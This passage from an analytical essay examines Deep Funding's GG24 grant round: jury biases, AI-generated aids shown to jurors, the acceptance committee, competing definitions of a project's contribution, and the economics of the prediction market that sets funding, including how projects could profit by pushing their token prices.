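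The individual cases explain why. Jurors gave high weights to node programs and specifications, which no other repository imports, but only moderate weight to blst, a cryptography library on which 26 of the listed repositories depend. Here the jury is probably closer to the truth than the metric. Every node program has to follow the specifications, but that reliance does not appear in a list of imported code.

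Anas also found that GitHub stars gave too much weight to niche libraries such as web3j and too little to the specifications for Ethereum's consensus rules. Jurors were clearly not just ranking repositories by their popularity on GitHub, which is some evidence against a crude fame bias. It is weaker evidence against a bias toward repositories that are famous among Ethereum's own developers, who know the specifications very well.

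### The mini-contest on past funding

The first Deep Funding contest had no jurors, and so avoided their biases. According to Deep Funding's project page, entrants predicted how much money projects had received from 2019 to 2024 through the funding channels Open Collective, Gitcoin, Optimism and Octant. The organisers received 15 submissions they considered high quality, which competed for $20,000. The non-profit Eval Science hosts the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The file of about 3,410 comparisons dates from December 2024.

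Grant records have advantages as a prediction target. They provided over five times as many comparisons as the trial's public jury file, and nobody had to guess a multiplier. But they record what donors and committees decided, which depends on who applied, how well they campaigned and how much money was available. A valuable project backed by a company may never have asked for a grant.

The data also included Octant, the programme whose allocations Yeung and colleagues criticise. An entrant who predicted past funding perfectly would have reproduced the kind of allocation Deep Funding was meant to improve on.

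Some of this history was reused in GG24. One entrant in the GG24 write-up thread trained a model of the dependency weights on many kinds of data, including average weights from 2,387 of the mini-contest's comparisons. If earlier donors overlooked a project, such a model can repeat the oversight in the next round. The entrant also used Gasquez's published Arbitron weights, calculated by six ranking methods.

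### Suggestions on the jurors' screen

Gasquez's weights also influence what GG24's jurors see. Niemerg used one set of them, the "elo weights", to build both AI aids in the application. (Elo is a rating method best known from chess.) He chose these weights because he expected them to be reasonably close to jurors' evaluations.

For the project summaries, he gave a language model each repository's Elo rank and four sample summaries showing how to describe projects at different levels of importance. He wanted to replace promotional language with facts, such as a program's share of the network. For the suggested answers, he turned the Elo weights into a choice and a multiplier for each pair. He then told a language model to disagree with them less than 10% of the time and to write an explanation. Jurors also pick their favourites from a list sorted by estimated value, and one juror noticed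 that the repositories at the top got disproportionate attention.

This creates a loop, because a model chosen because it is expected to agree with jurors helps to shape their answers, which the organisers then use to judge models. Suppose a juror would have called A twice as valuable as B, but sees a suggestion of 8 times, moves a quarter of the way towards it on the log scale, and answers 2.8. Under the squared log error used in 2025, the error for an entrant who submitted a ratio of 8 would fall from 1.92 to 1.08, although the entrant knows no more about either repository. The error for an entrant who had correctly predicted the juror's unaided answer would rise from 0 to 0.12.

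If every juror moved by the same fraction f, the squared error of an entry identical to the suggestions would shrink to:

(1 − f)² × original error

Gasquez did nothing improper by publishing his weights, and Niemerg has been open about using them. He also invited model builders from earlier contests to contribute suggestions, but none had by the time he wrote.

There are good reasons to give jurors the aids, since no juror knows all 98 repositories well. Jurors told Niemerg that the summaries gave them more confidence, and several judged pairs they might otherwise have skipped. An explained suggestion also gives a knowledgeable juror something specific to dispute. If the suggestions are better than what most jurors would answer alone, they bring the final weights closer to the true ones but also make the jury less useful for comparing models.

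Niemerg doesn't say how often jurors followed the suggestions. The organisers could find out by hiding them on a random half of the pairs. If jurors agreed with the hidden suggestions 65% of the time and the visible ones 75% of the time, detecting the difference reliably would take about 650 comparisons. That is over three times as many as GG24 had for seed repositories at the time of the organisers' update. An easier precaution would be to hide every suggestion until the juror has answered, then let the juror revise the answer, and to save both versions.

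The loop is tighter for dependencies, because Niemerg's AI weights provide the market's starting prices and also fill in the table that maintainers correct. A maintainer shown around 70 dependencies might change four to seven, and could leave the rest alone either because they agree with the weights or because they didn't examine them closely. Still, for the three repositories with public data, the AI's weights would score about 0.346 against the maintainers', so the corrections moved roughly 17% of the dependency money. In one session, a maintainer raised a dependency's weight because of upcoming protocol work that the AI had no information about, which is the sort of knowledge the procedure is meant to collect.

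### The committee that accepts judgments

The three-person committee that accepts or rejects jurors' answers in GG24 can add new members by a two-to-one vote, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. The organisers describe the committee as a stopgap that "holds significant power" and have asked for advice on its design. They plan to track the percentage of judgments it accepts, but did not publish a figure in that update.

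The committee can change the jury's average even if all its members act in good faith. Suppose half the jurors say A is 4 times as valuable as B, and the other half say B is twice as valuable as A. Their average on the log scale puts A at 1.4 times B. If the committee accepts twice as many answers favouring A as answers favouring B, the average rises to 2. This could easily happen if A is better known, because jurors can find more facts to support choosing it.

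An open jury needs some filter, since one careless multiplier can move a lot of money. Written reasons also let the committee catch factual mistakes, which a formula such as Huber loss can't detect. But well-argued opinions aren't necessarily representative, and rejecting an answer for poor writing also discards the juror's opinion.

The current committee also has a conflict of interest. Two of its members come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose repositories are among the 98. The third, Mehta, helps to run Deep Funding, whose repository is also on the list. Nothing suggests that any of them has favoured these projects, but they could avoid the conflict by leaving decisions about those repositories to others. Publishing the rejected answers alongside the accepted ones would let anyone fit the weights with and without the rejected answers and see how much money the filter shifted between projects.

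Forecasters know who these three people are, so they can also consider the committee's likely preferences. Yeung and colleagues hoped to prevent this by hiding the jurors' identities.

### What contribution could mean

Gitcoin's page for the round lists the jury's task as providing "Ground Truth Data". That would be literally correct only if there were a fact about each project's contribution for jurors to report, but people can reasonably define contribution in several ways.

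Suppose Ethereum needs a specification and at least one of three interchangeable programs that implement it. Together they produce a value of 100, and without the specification or without any program they produce nothing. Three ways of assigning credit give very different answers:

| How to assign credit | Specification | Each program |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost if it alone disappeared | 100 | 0 |
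| Half to each necessary part, divided among its substitutes | 50 | 16.7 |
| Average value added, over all orders in which the four could have appeared | 75 | 8.3 |

The last rule is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide the proceeds of joint work. Under this rule, the specification is worth 9 times as much as each program, while dividing by necessary parts gives a multiplier of 3. If jurors go by what would be lost, the multiplier is infinite, which a juror might enter as 999. Three jurors could agree on every fact about the software and still answer 3, 9 and 999. The organisers would record this as noise, and a robust fit would mostly discard the largest answer.

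All three rules concern value that already exists. A funder who wants to help Ethereum grow should care more about what the next dollar would achieve. A finished specification might need almost no work, while development of a small security tool might stop without a grant. A jury that measures past value accurately would be badly biased as a measure of future value, so the size of any bias depends on which of the two the funder wants to measure.

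Ash compared several estimated qualities of 50 GG24 repositories with their public jury weights. Maturity, current importance, adoption and irreplaceability were strong signals of a high weight, while funding need and future promise were negative or risky signals. This suggests that jurors reward value already delivered, which would conflict with innotech-ai's wish to count the value of future work. But mature projects also tend to be widely used and hard to replace, so Ash's comparison can't separate those qualities.

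Niemerg had to choose a definition when he built the dependency weights. He told the language model to consider five things:

- how much of the parent project's functionality relies on the dependency;
- what would break without it;
- how hard it would be to replace;
- how much work the parent project would otherwise have had to do;
- how much of the task it handles compared with the parent's own code.

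These questions are sensible. Three of them are about what would happen without the dependency, but none is about what more funding would achieve. Jurors comparing seed repositories get no such list and simply decide which repository is more valuable to Ethereum.

If the jury's collective preference defines the right allocation, as *Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment* implies, then jurors have no shared bias to remove. Anyone who takes this view must still decide whether to count jurors' pairwise answers or their judgment of the resulting weights, because the two can conflict. Gasquez notes in *Deep Funding* that jurors in the trial found a 30% weight for the repository of Ethereum Improvement Proposals unreasonable, even though the figure came from their own pairwise answers.

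### Checks from outside the jury

No single outside measure can replace the jury, but different measures could test it for particular errors.

The organisers could test for fame bias with juror comparisons between projects of the same kind that have similar numbers of users but are not equally well known. If fame made no difference, the better-known project would win about half of these comparisons. If it won 70 out of 100, that would be strong evidence that fame matters, or that better-known projects tend to have some benefit that user numbers don't capture. The organisers would have to examine individual cases to tell which explanation is right. Most kinds of Ethereum software have only a few projects, so collecting 100 suitable pairs would probably take several rounds.

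Replaceability is easier to check for dependencies than for whole projects. Developers sometimes remove or replace a library, and their records show roughly how much work it took. If maintainers had given high weights to libraries that they later replaced in an afternoon, the weights would be poor measures of replaceability. The organisers could also ask several engineers to estimate how much work it would take to replace a dependency before they saw the AI's weights.

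Testing future value requires giving out money and seeing what changes. The organisers could take a group of small projects with nearly equal weights, choose half at random for a larger grant, and compare the two halves' releases and users a year later. GG24 already allows a rough version of this comparison, between projects just above and just below its cut-off, because it admitted the top 80 of 201 candidates as ranked by the winning model. But few projects were close to the cut-off, and an equal split would have given each of the 98 repositories only about $3,600, which is too little to change most projects visibly.

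The organisers plan to track one simple outcome: how many of the roughly 3,000 repositories due to receive money ever claim it. Unclaimed money would show that those payments had funded no new work. It wouldn't show that the jury misjudged past contributions, because a project can have contributed a great deal and never collect its share.

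## Replacing the contest with a prediction market

GG24 divides its fund using market prices from Seer, a trading platform where people bet on the weights and originality scores that the jury will produce. Contest entrants can trade on their models' estimates, but no submission sets the allocation directly.

### How the seed-repository market works

Yeung and colleagues designed the market around one token per repository:

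1. Anyone can exchange one unit of currency (taken here to be a dollar) for a full set, which contains one token for every repository. Anyone can also exchange a full set back for a dollar.
2. An automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, buys and sells the individual tokens. Each purchase raises a token's price and each sale lowers it.
3. Traders buy the tokens they think are too cheap and sell the ones they think are too expensive.
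4. At the end, each token pays its repository's jury-fitted weight, so a weight of 0.03 pays 3 cents.
5. The organisers divide the fund according to the market prices.

The jury-fitted weights sum to 1, so a full set of tokens always pays exactly $1. This also keeps the sum of the prices close to $1. If the prices added up to $1.05, a trader could buy a full set for $1 and sell the tokens separately for a profit.

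In the earlier example, repositories A, B and C had jury-fitted weights of 0.63, 0.22 and 0.15. Suppose their tokens trade at 50, 30 and 20 cents. A trader who buys 100 A tokens for $50 later receives $63. Another trader, who thinks B is overpriced, can buy 100 full sets for $100, sell the B tokens for $30 and keep the others, which pay $78, for a profit of $8. (Large trades would earn less per token because they move the price.)

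A trader who wants the highest expected profit buys until the price reaches the average of what the token might pay. Traders therefore estimate an average, while contestants in GG24 do best by submitting something closer to a median. The averages sum to 1, but the medians may not. In the earlier example where one of three repositories will get 80% and nobody knows which, each token is worth a third of a dollar.

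### Tokens for scores the jury may never give

The seed-repository market needs a jury-fitted weight for each of its 98 repositories, but 39 of them are missing from the public comparisons. The organisers will need more juror answers about those 39, or a rule for isolated repositories, before they can pay out every token.

The originality and dependency markets can work with fewer judgments. For originality, Yeung and colleagues let traders exchange a dollar for a set of conditional tokens, one for each repository. If the jury scores s repositories, the token for each scored repository pays 1/s of a dollar and the other tokens pay nothing. Traders can split a conditional token into an UP token and a DOWN token. If the repository's originality score is 0.8, UP receives 80% of the conditional token's value and DOWN receives 20%.

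Suppose the jury scores 20 repositories. If a repository scores 0.8, its conditional token pays 5 cents, with 4 going to the UP token and 1 to the DOWN token. Traders pay for UP tokens with the same repository's conditional tokens. If the jury never scores that repository, the UP tokens and the conditional tokens are both worthless, so the trade has no effect. Traders can therefore price every repository as if the jury were going to score it. The dependency market uses the same method. If the jury judges a repository's dependencies, each dependency's token pays according to that dependency's weight.

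The method assumes that the organisers choose at random which repositories to judge. Suppose a repository's originality is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, but the organisers will ask the jury only if they learn that most of the code is copied, in which case the score will be 0.6. The right price for UP is then 0.6, even though the average score is 0.75.

*16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*, a post by the online dispute-resolution project Kleros, describes a plan to use the same approach for property. Traders would estimate the value of a whole pool of properties, and professionals would appraise only some of them.

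### Why its designers prefer a market

The designers left the contest format partly because duplicate entries gain nothing when influence depends on money staked. They also wanted participants to be able to specialise. A contest entrant has to submit 98 weights, whereas someone who knows only cryptography libraries can trade only those tokens. Builders who trust their models can also stake more and move prices further. Yeung and colleagues expect recurring markets to need less manual work than repeated contests.

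The market also pays traders for moving prices towards the jury's weights rather than for finishing first, so they have less reason to gamble on extreme estimates.

But the market does reward being early. Gasquez worries that good modellers may stay away because when they enter matters more than how good their model is. Suppose a token costs 3 cents and will pay 10. The first trader roughly estimates its value at 8 cents and buys until the price reaches 8. The second correctly estimates 10 and buys from 8 to 10. If the price rises steadily with each purchase, the first trader makes about 11 times as much profit as the second.

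Subsidies weaken the argument that traders have something to lose. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* explains that Seer gives some traders credits, letting them keep any profit and, if they lose, return only what is left. Suppose a trader with $200 in credits finds a bet with a 40% chance of doubling the money and a 60% chance of losing it all. The bet loses $40 on average, but the trader's own expected gain is $80. These terms are a reasonable way to attract people without capital, but the bets they make are weaker evidence of confidence.

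### What the markets have produced

In the trial run, traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy, five made a profit and three made minor losses. The organisers don't describe the other two results. Profits for half of such a small group are little evidence of how accurate the prices were, though the organisers consider the outcome good news.

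The liquidity figures are more informative. Liquidity is the money and tokens a sponsor gives the market maker to trade with. The organisers provided about $44,000 and got back about $38,000. They call the loss of about $6,000 the cost of obtaining information, on the assumption that the market ended closer to the jury than it started.

Their figures partly support that assumption. Traders as a group can profit at the market maker's expense only by moving prices, on balance, towards what the tokens eventually pay. This reasoning holds only if the liquidity stayed in place throughout, and it doesn't show how large the improvement was.

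The choice of formula affected traders as well as projects. The token for the Ethereum Improvement Proposals repository paid 30 cents under the trial's Huber fit, but would have paid 17 cents under duemelin's least-squares weights. A trader who had bought it at the price implied by an equal split of the fund would have paid 2.2 cents. Some of the traders' profits may have come from anticipating the formula's effects.

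Trading in GG24 was much lighter. In duemelin's thread, Mmezirim describes using a subsidy of about $200 to trade on his model. Eight traders with similar subsidies could have made all $1,500 of the trades reported in the organisers' update. No final trading or payout figures for the round appear to be public.

The organisers haven't published a comparison of the trial market's accuracy with the contest's. The closest substitute is Ash's work on GG24, described in Anas's thread. Copying the market prices gave a public score of 0.3879, and Ash's best model before the organisers released any jury weights scored 0.2504. A score of 0.3879 means that about $68,000 of the fund would go to different repositories than under the jury-fitted weights, and a score of 0.2504 means that about $44,000 would.

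This comparison favours Ash's model, because Ash had tuned it with repeated feedback from the same ranking. There was also so little trading that the market's prices were still largely those of the trial's winning model. Some entrants also use Seer prices as an input to their models, which makes the two methods harder to separate. A fair test would freeze the prices and submissions on the same day, then score the prices, submissions and starting weights against new jury answers.

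### When pushing a price pays

The organisers argue that a project which tries to inflate its price only gives money to other traders. In their example, a project buys its own UP token until the originality price reaches 1.0, but the jury scores its originality at 0.8. Each UP token then pays 80 cents, so the project loses money on its purchases. Gitcoin makes the same argument about projects that bribe their communities to support them, since other traders can profit by bringing the price back down.

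The argument is correct about the trading loss, but it leaves out the grant. In the earlier example of a repository with a weight of 0.1, raising the originality price from 0.8 to 1.0 adds $7,000 to what the repository keeps, at its dependencies' expense. Pushing the price up is profitable if the trading loss is smaller than this gain.

Suppose the price rises steadily as the project buys, nobody trades against it, and the jury gives a score of 0.8. The project pays 90 cents per token on average to reach 1.0 and loses 10 cents on each. The outcome depends on how many tokens the push takes, which depends on liquidity:

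| Tokens needed to reach 1.0 | Trading loss | Net gain from reaching 1.0 | Most profitable price | Net gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | $700 | $6,300 | 1.00 | $6,300 |
| 35,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 | 1.00 | $3,500 |
| 70,000 | $7,000 | $0 | 0.90 | $1,750 |
| 140,000 | $14,000 | −$7,000 | 0.85 | $875 |

The grant grows in proportion to the rise in price, but the trading loss grows with the square of that rise. If no one trades in the other direction, a small enough push to the price is therefore always profitable. Greater liquidity makes the most profitable push smaller but does not eliminate the profit.

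The conditional tokens could make the loss much smaller than the one in the table. If the organisers choose repositories at random, a conditional token is worth one 98th of a dollar on average, regardless of how many repositories the jury scores. The $7,000 loss in the third row would then fall to about $71. The project would have to lock up about $63,000 in full sets until the market settled, but it would get nearly all of this back from the other repositories' tokens. In the organisers' later example, an UP token pays 80 cents, so the version on Seer may use larger payouts.

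A project has a similar opportunity to gain by raising its own seed repository's weight. An increase from 2% to 3% brings in $3,500 before deducting the dependencies' share. If this takes $1,000 of token purchases, the project buys 40,000 tokens at an average of 2.5 cents and loses about $200 when each pays out 2 cents.

### What counter-traders can do

Counter-traders can make these pushes expensive, especially in the originality market. If a project keeps the price of UP at 95 cents and the jury will give a score of 0.8, a DOWN token costs 5 cents and pays 20 cents. With whole-dollar payouts, $1,750 buys 35,000 DOWN tokens. To keep the price at 95 cents, the project would have to buy another 35,000 UP tokens and lose 15 cents on each, or $5,250. This loss would cancel everything it gained from the higher originality price.

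This is a good argument for the market, although $1,750 was more than the total value of GG24's trades at the time of the update. Somebody would also have to notice the push and be fairly sure of the jury's eventual score.

Counter-trading is much harder in the seed-repository market. If a repository's token trades at 3 cents but will pay 2, a trader who owns none has to buy a full set for $1, sell that token and hold the others, which will pay 98 cents. This ties up 97 cents to earn 1 cent. To cancel the project's $3,500 gain this way, traders would have to buy 350,000 full sets and tie up about $340,000, almost as much as the entire fund. Traders who already own the token could sell it without buying full sets, but a small repository may have few of them.

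Gasquez also points out that a project might push up its price at the last minute, when others have no time to respond. The organisers could reduce this risk by using the average price over several weeks or by choosing the closing time at random. The project would then have to keep the price up for longer.

### When jury scores replace prices

A jury score can remove the gain from a push if the organisers use it instead of the price. Suppose a push brings in $7,000 if it succeeds and causes a trading loss of $10,000 if the jury judges the repository. If the jury doesn't judge it, the trade has no effect. With q for the chance of being judged, the project's expected gain is:

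- 7,000 − 10,000q, if the price always sets the grant;
- 7,000 × (1 − q) − 10,000q, if the jury's score replaces the price whenever there is one.

The first rule deters the push only if the jury judges more than 70% of repositories, while the second requires just over 41%. If the jury judges every repository and its scores always replace prices, a push can only lose money.

GG24's rules are in between, because evaluators or operators may overrule a price only if they suspect manipulation or see high volatility. Gitcoin's example, a model that gives zero to every repository except one, would be easy to spot, but a rise in originality from 0.80 to 0.85 would look like ordinary trading. Yeung and colleagues would also let anyone pay for a jury evaluation. They expect the threat of an evaluation to deter manipulation so well that few would be needed, but it works only if somebody is suspicious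 enough to pay.

For seed repositories, the organisers need a complete set of jury-fitted weights anyway to settle the market. They could pay projects directly from those weights, as Gasquez suggests, and projects would then have no reason to inflate their prices. But the allocation would include all of the jury's noise, which the market is supposed to reduce. As a compromise, the organisers could average the price and the jury-fitted weight, which would halve the gain from pushing up a price but leave the trading loss unchanged.

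### The research on decision markets

The fifth reviewer of the 2025 write-ups raised the underlying objection in response to an entry by Lesaege, who co-designed the market. If a project's price determines what it is paid, people who can spend money to change that price have a clear opportunity to game the system. The reviewer was less worried about testing a market's predictions against a dataset, and still put the entry in the top five.

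A decision market is a market whose prices guide a choice. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) studies a problem that arises even when traders don't care which option wins. Suppose a funder will support whichever of two projects has the better forecast. Traders give project A a 70% chance of success and project B a 40% chance. An expert agrees about A but knows that B's chance is 60%.

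If the expert corrects only B's forecast, the funder still chooses A. Nobody learns how B would have done, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes A's forecast down to 50%, the funder chooses B, the worse project. The expert then profits from the correction to B and loses nothing on the false forecast about A, because nobody can test it.

Chen and co-authors prove that the funder can give traders a strict incentive to be honest only by choosing at random and giving every option some chance. The payout for the selected option must also be larger the less likely it was to be selected. If the funder gives the worse-looking project a 5% chance, it will occasionally have to choose that project, and forecasts about it must then count 20 times as much.

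Deep Funding mostly avoids this problem because the jury can judge a repository whether or not it receives money. The problem returns if prices influence which repositories the jury judges, such as when volatility triggers an evaluation. Random selection solves it, and the 1/s payout in Yeung and colleagues' design already makes the necessary correction when every repository has the same chance of being selected. If the jury judged volatile repositories more often, those repositories' tokens would have to pay proportionally less.

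However, random judging doesn't solve the reviewer's problem. The proof assumes traders care only about their trading profits, but a maintainer also receives a grant that depends on the price.

The organisers could instead use the market for advice. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* suggests that predictive models and markets can complement grant rounds, partly by detecting anomalies. A committee could investigate repositories whose prices differ sharply from their proposed grants. A maintainer could still try to influence the committee by trading to raise the price, but a higher price would no longer automatically increase the grant.

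### How liquidity changes the allocation

The organisers admit that the amount of liquidity has an "undue influence" on the final weights. Too much liquidity leaves prices almost fixed, and too little makes them swing wildly.

Suppose a trader with $200 thinks that a repository priced at 3% deserves 6%. If 1,000 tokens move the price by one percentage point, the trader can bring it to 6% for $135, which raises the repository's share of the GG24 fund from $10,500 to $21,000. If moving the price by one point takes 20,000 tokens, the same trader can spend the full $200 and raise the price only to about 3.3%, and the repository gets about $11,600.

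The starting weights matter more when liquidity is high or trading is light. *Lessons from Building Verdict* argues for choosing them carefully because good starting weights reduce the liquidity providers' losses and leave a reasonable allocation if few people trade. The second reason is sensible, but a lightly traded market then pays projects mainly according to the model that set its starting weights.

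The current market maker is a version of the one used by Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, and offers liquidity only within a limited price range. The organisers want to explore alternatives based on Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. Under this rule, if the market maker has sold qᵢ tokens of repository i, the token's price is:

exp(qᵢ / b) / Σ exp(qⱼ / b)

The prices always sum to 1, and b controls the liquidity. Raising a price from 3% to 6% costs about $31 if b is $1,000 and $314 if b is $10,000. The organisers would therefore still influence the allocation by choosing b.

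Setting b high enough to prevent manipulation would be impractical. It would have to exceed $1.8 million before pushing a price from 2% to 3% lost more than the $3,500 it brings in. If traders then moved prices from an equal split to the Zipf weights that the organisers expect, and the jury agreed, the market maker would lose about $1.65 million in a round that distributes $350,000.

The organisers are most interested in a liquidity-sensitive version of the rule, which increases b as traders buy more tokens. Prices move easily at first and become steadier as more money enters, so the organisers don't have to guess how much trading there will be. They would still have to choose how quickly b grows, and early traders would have more influence per dollar. This version's prices also sum to slightly more than 1, so the organisers would need to rescale them before dividing the fund.
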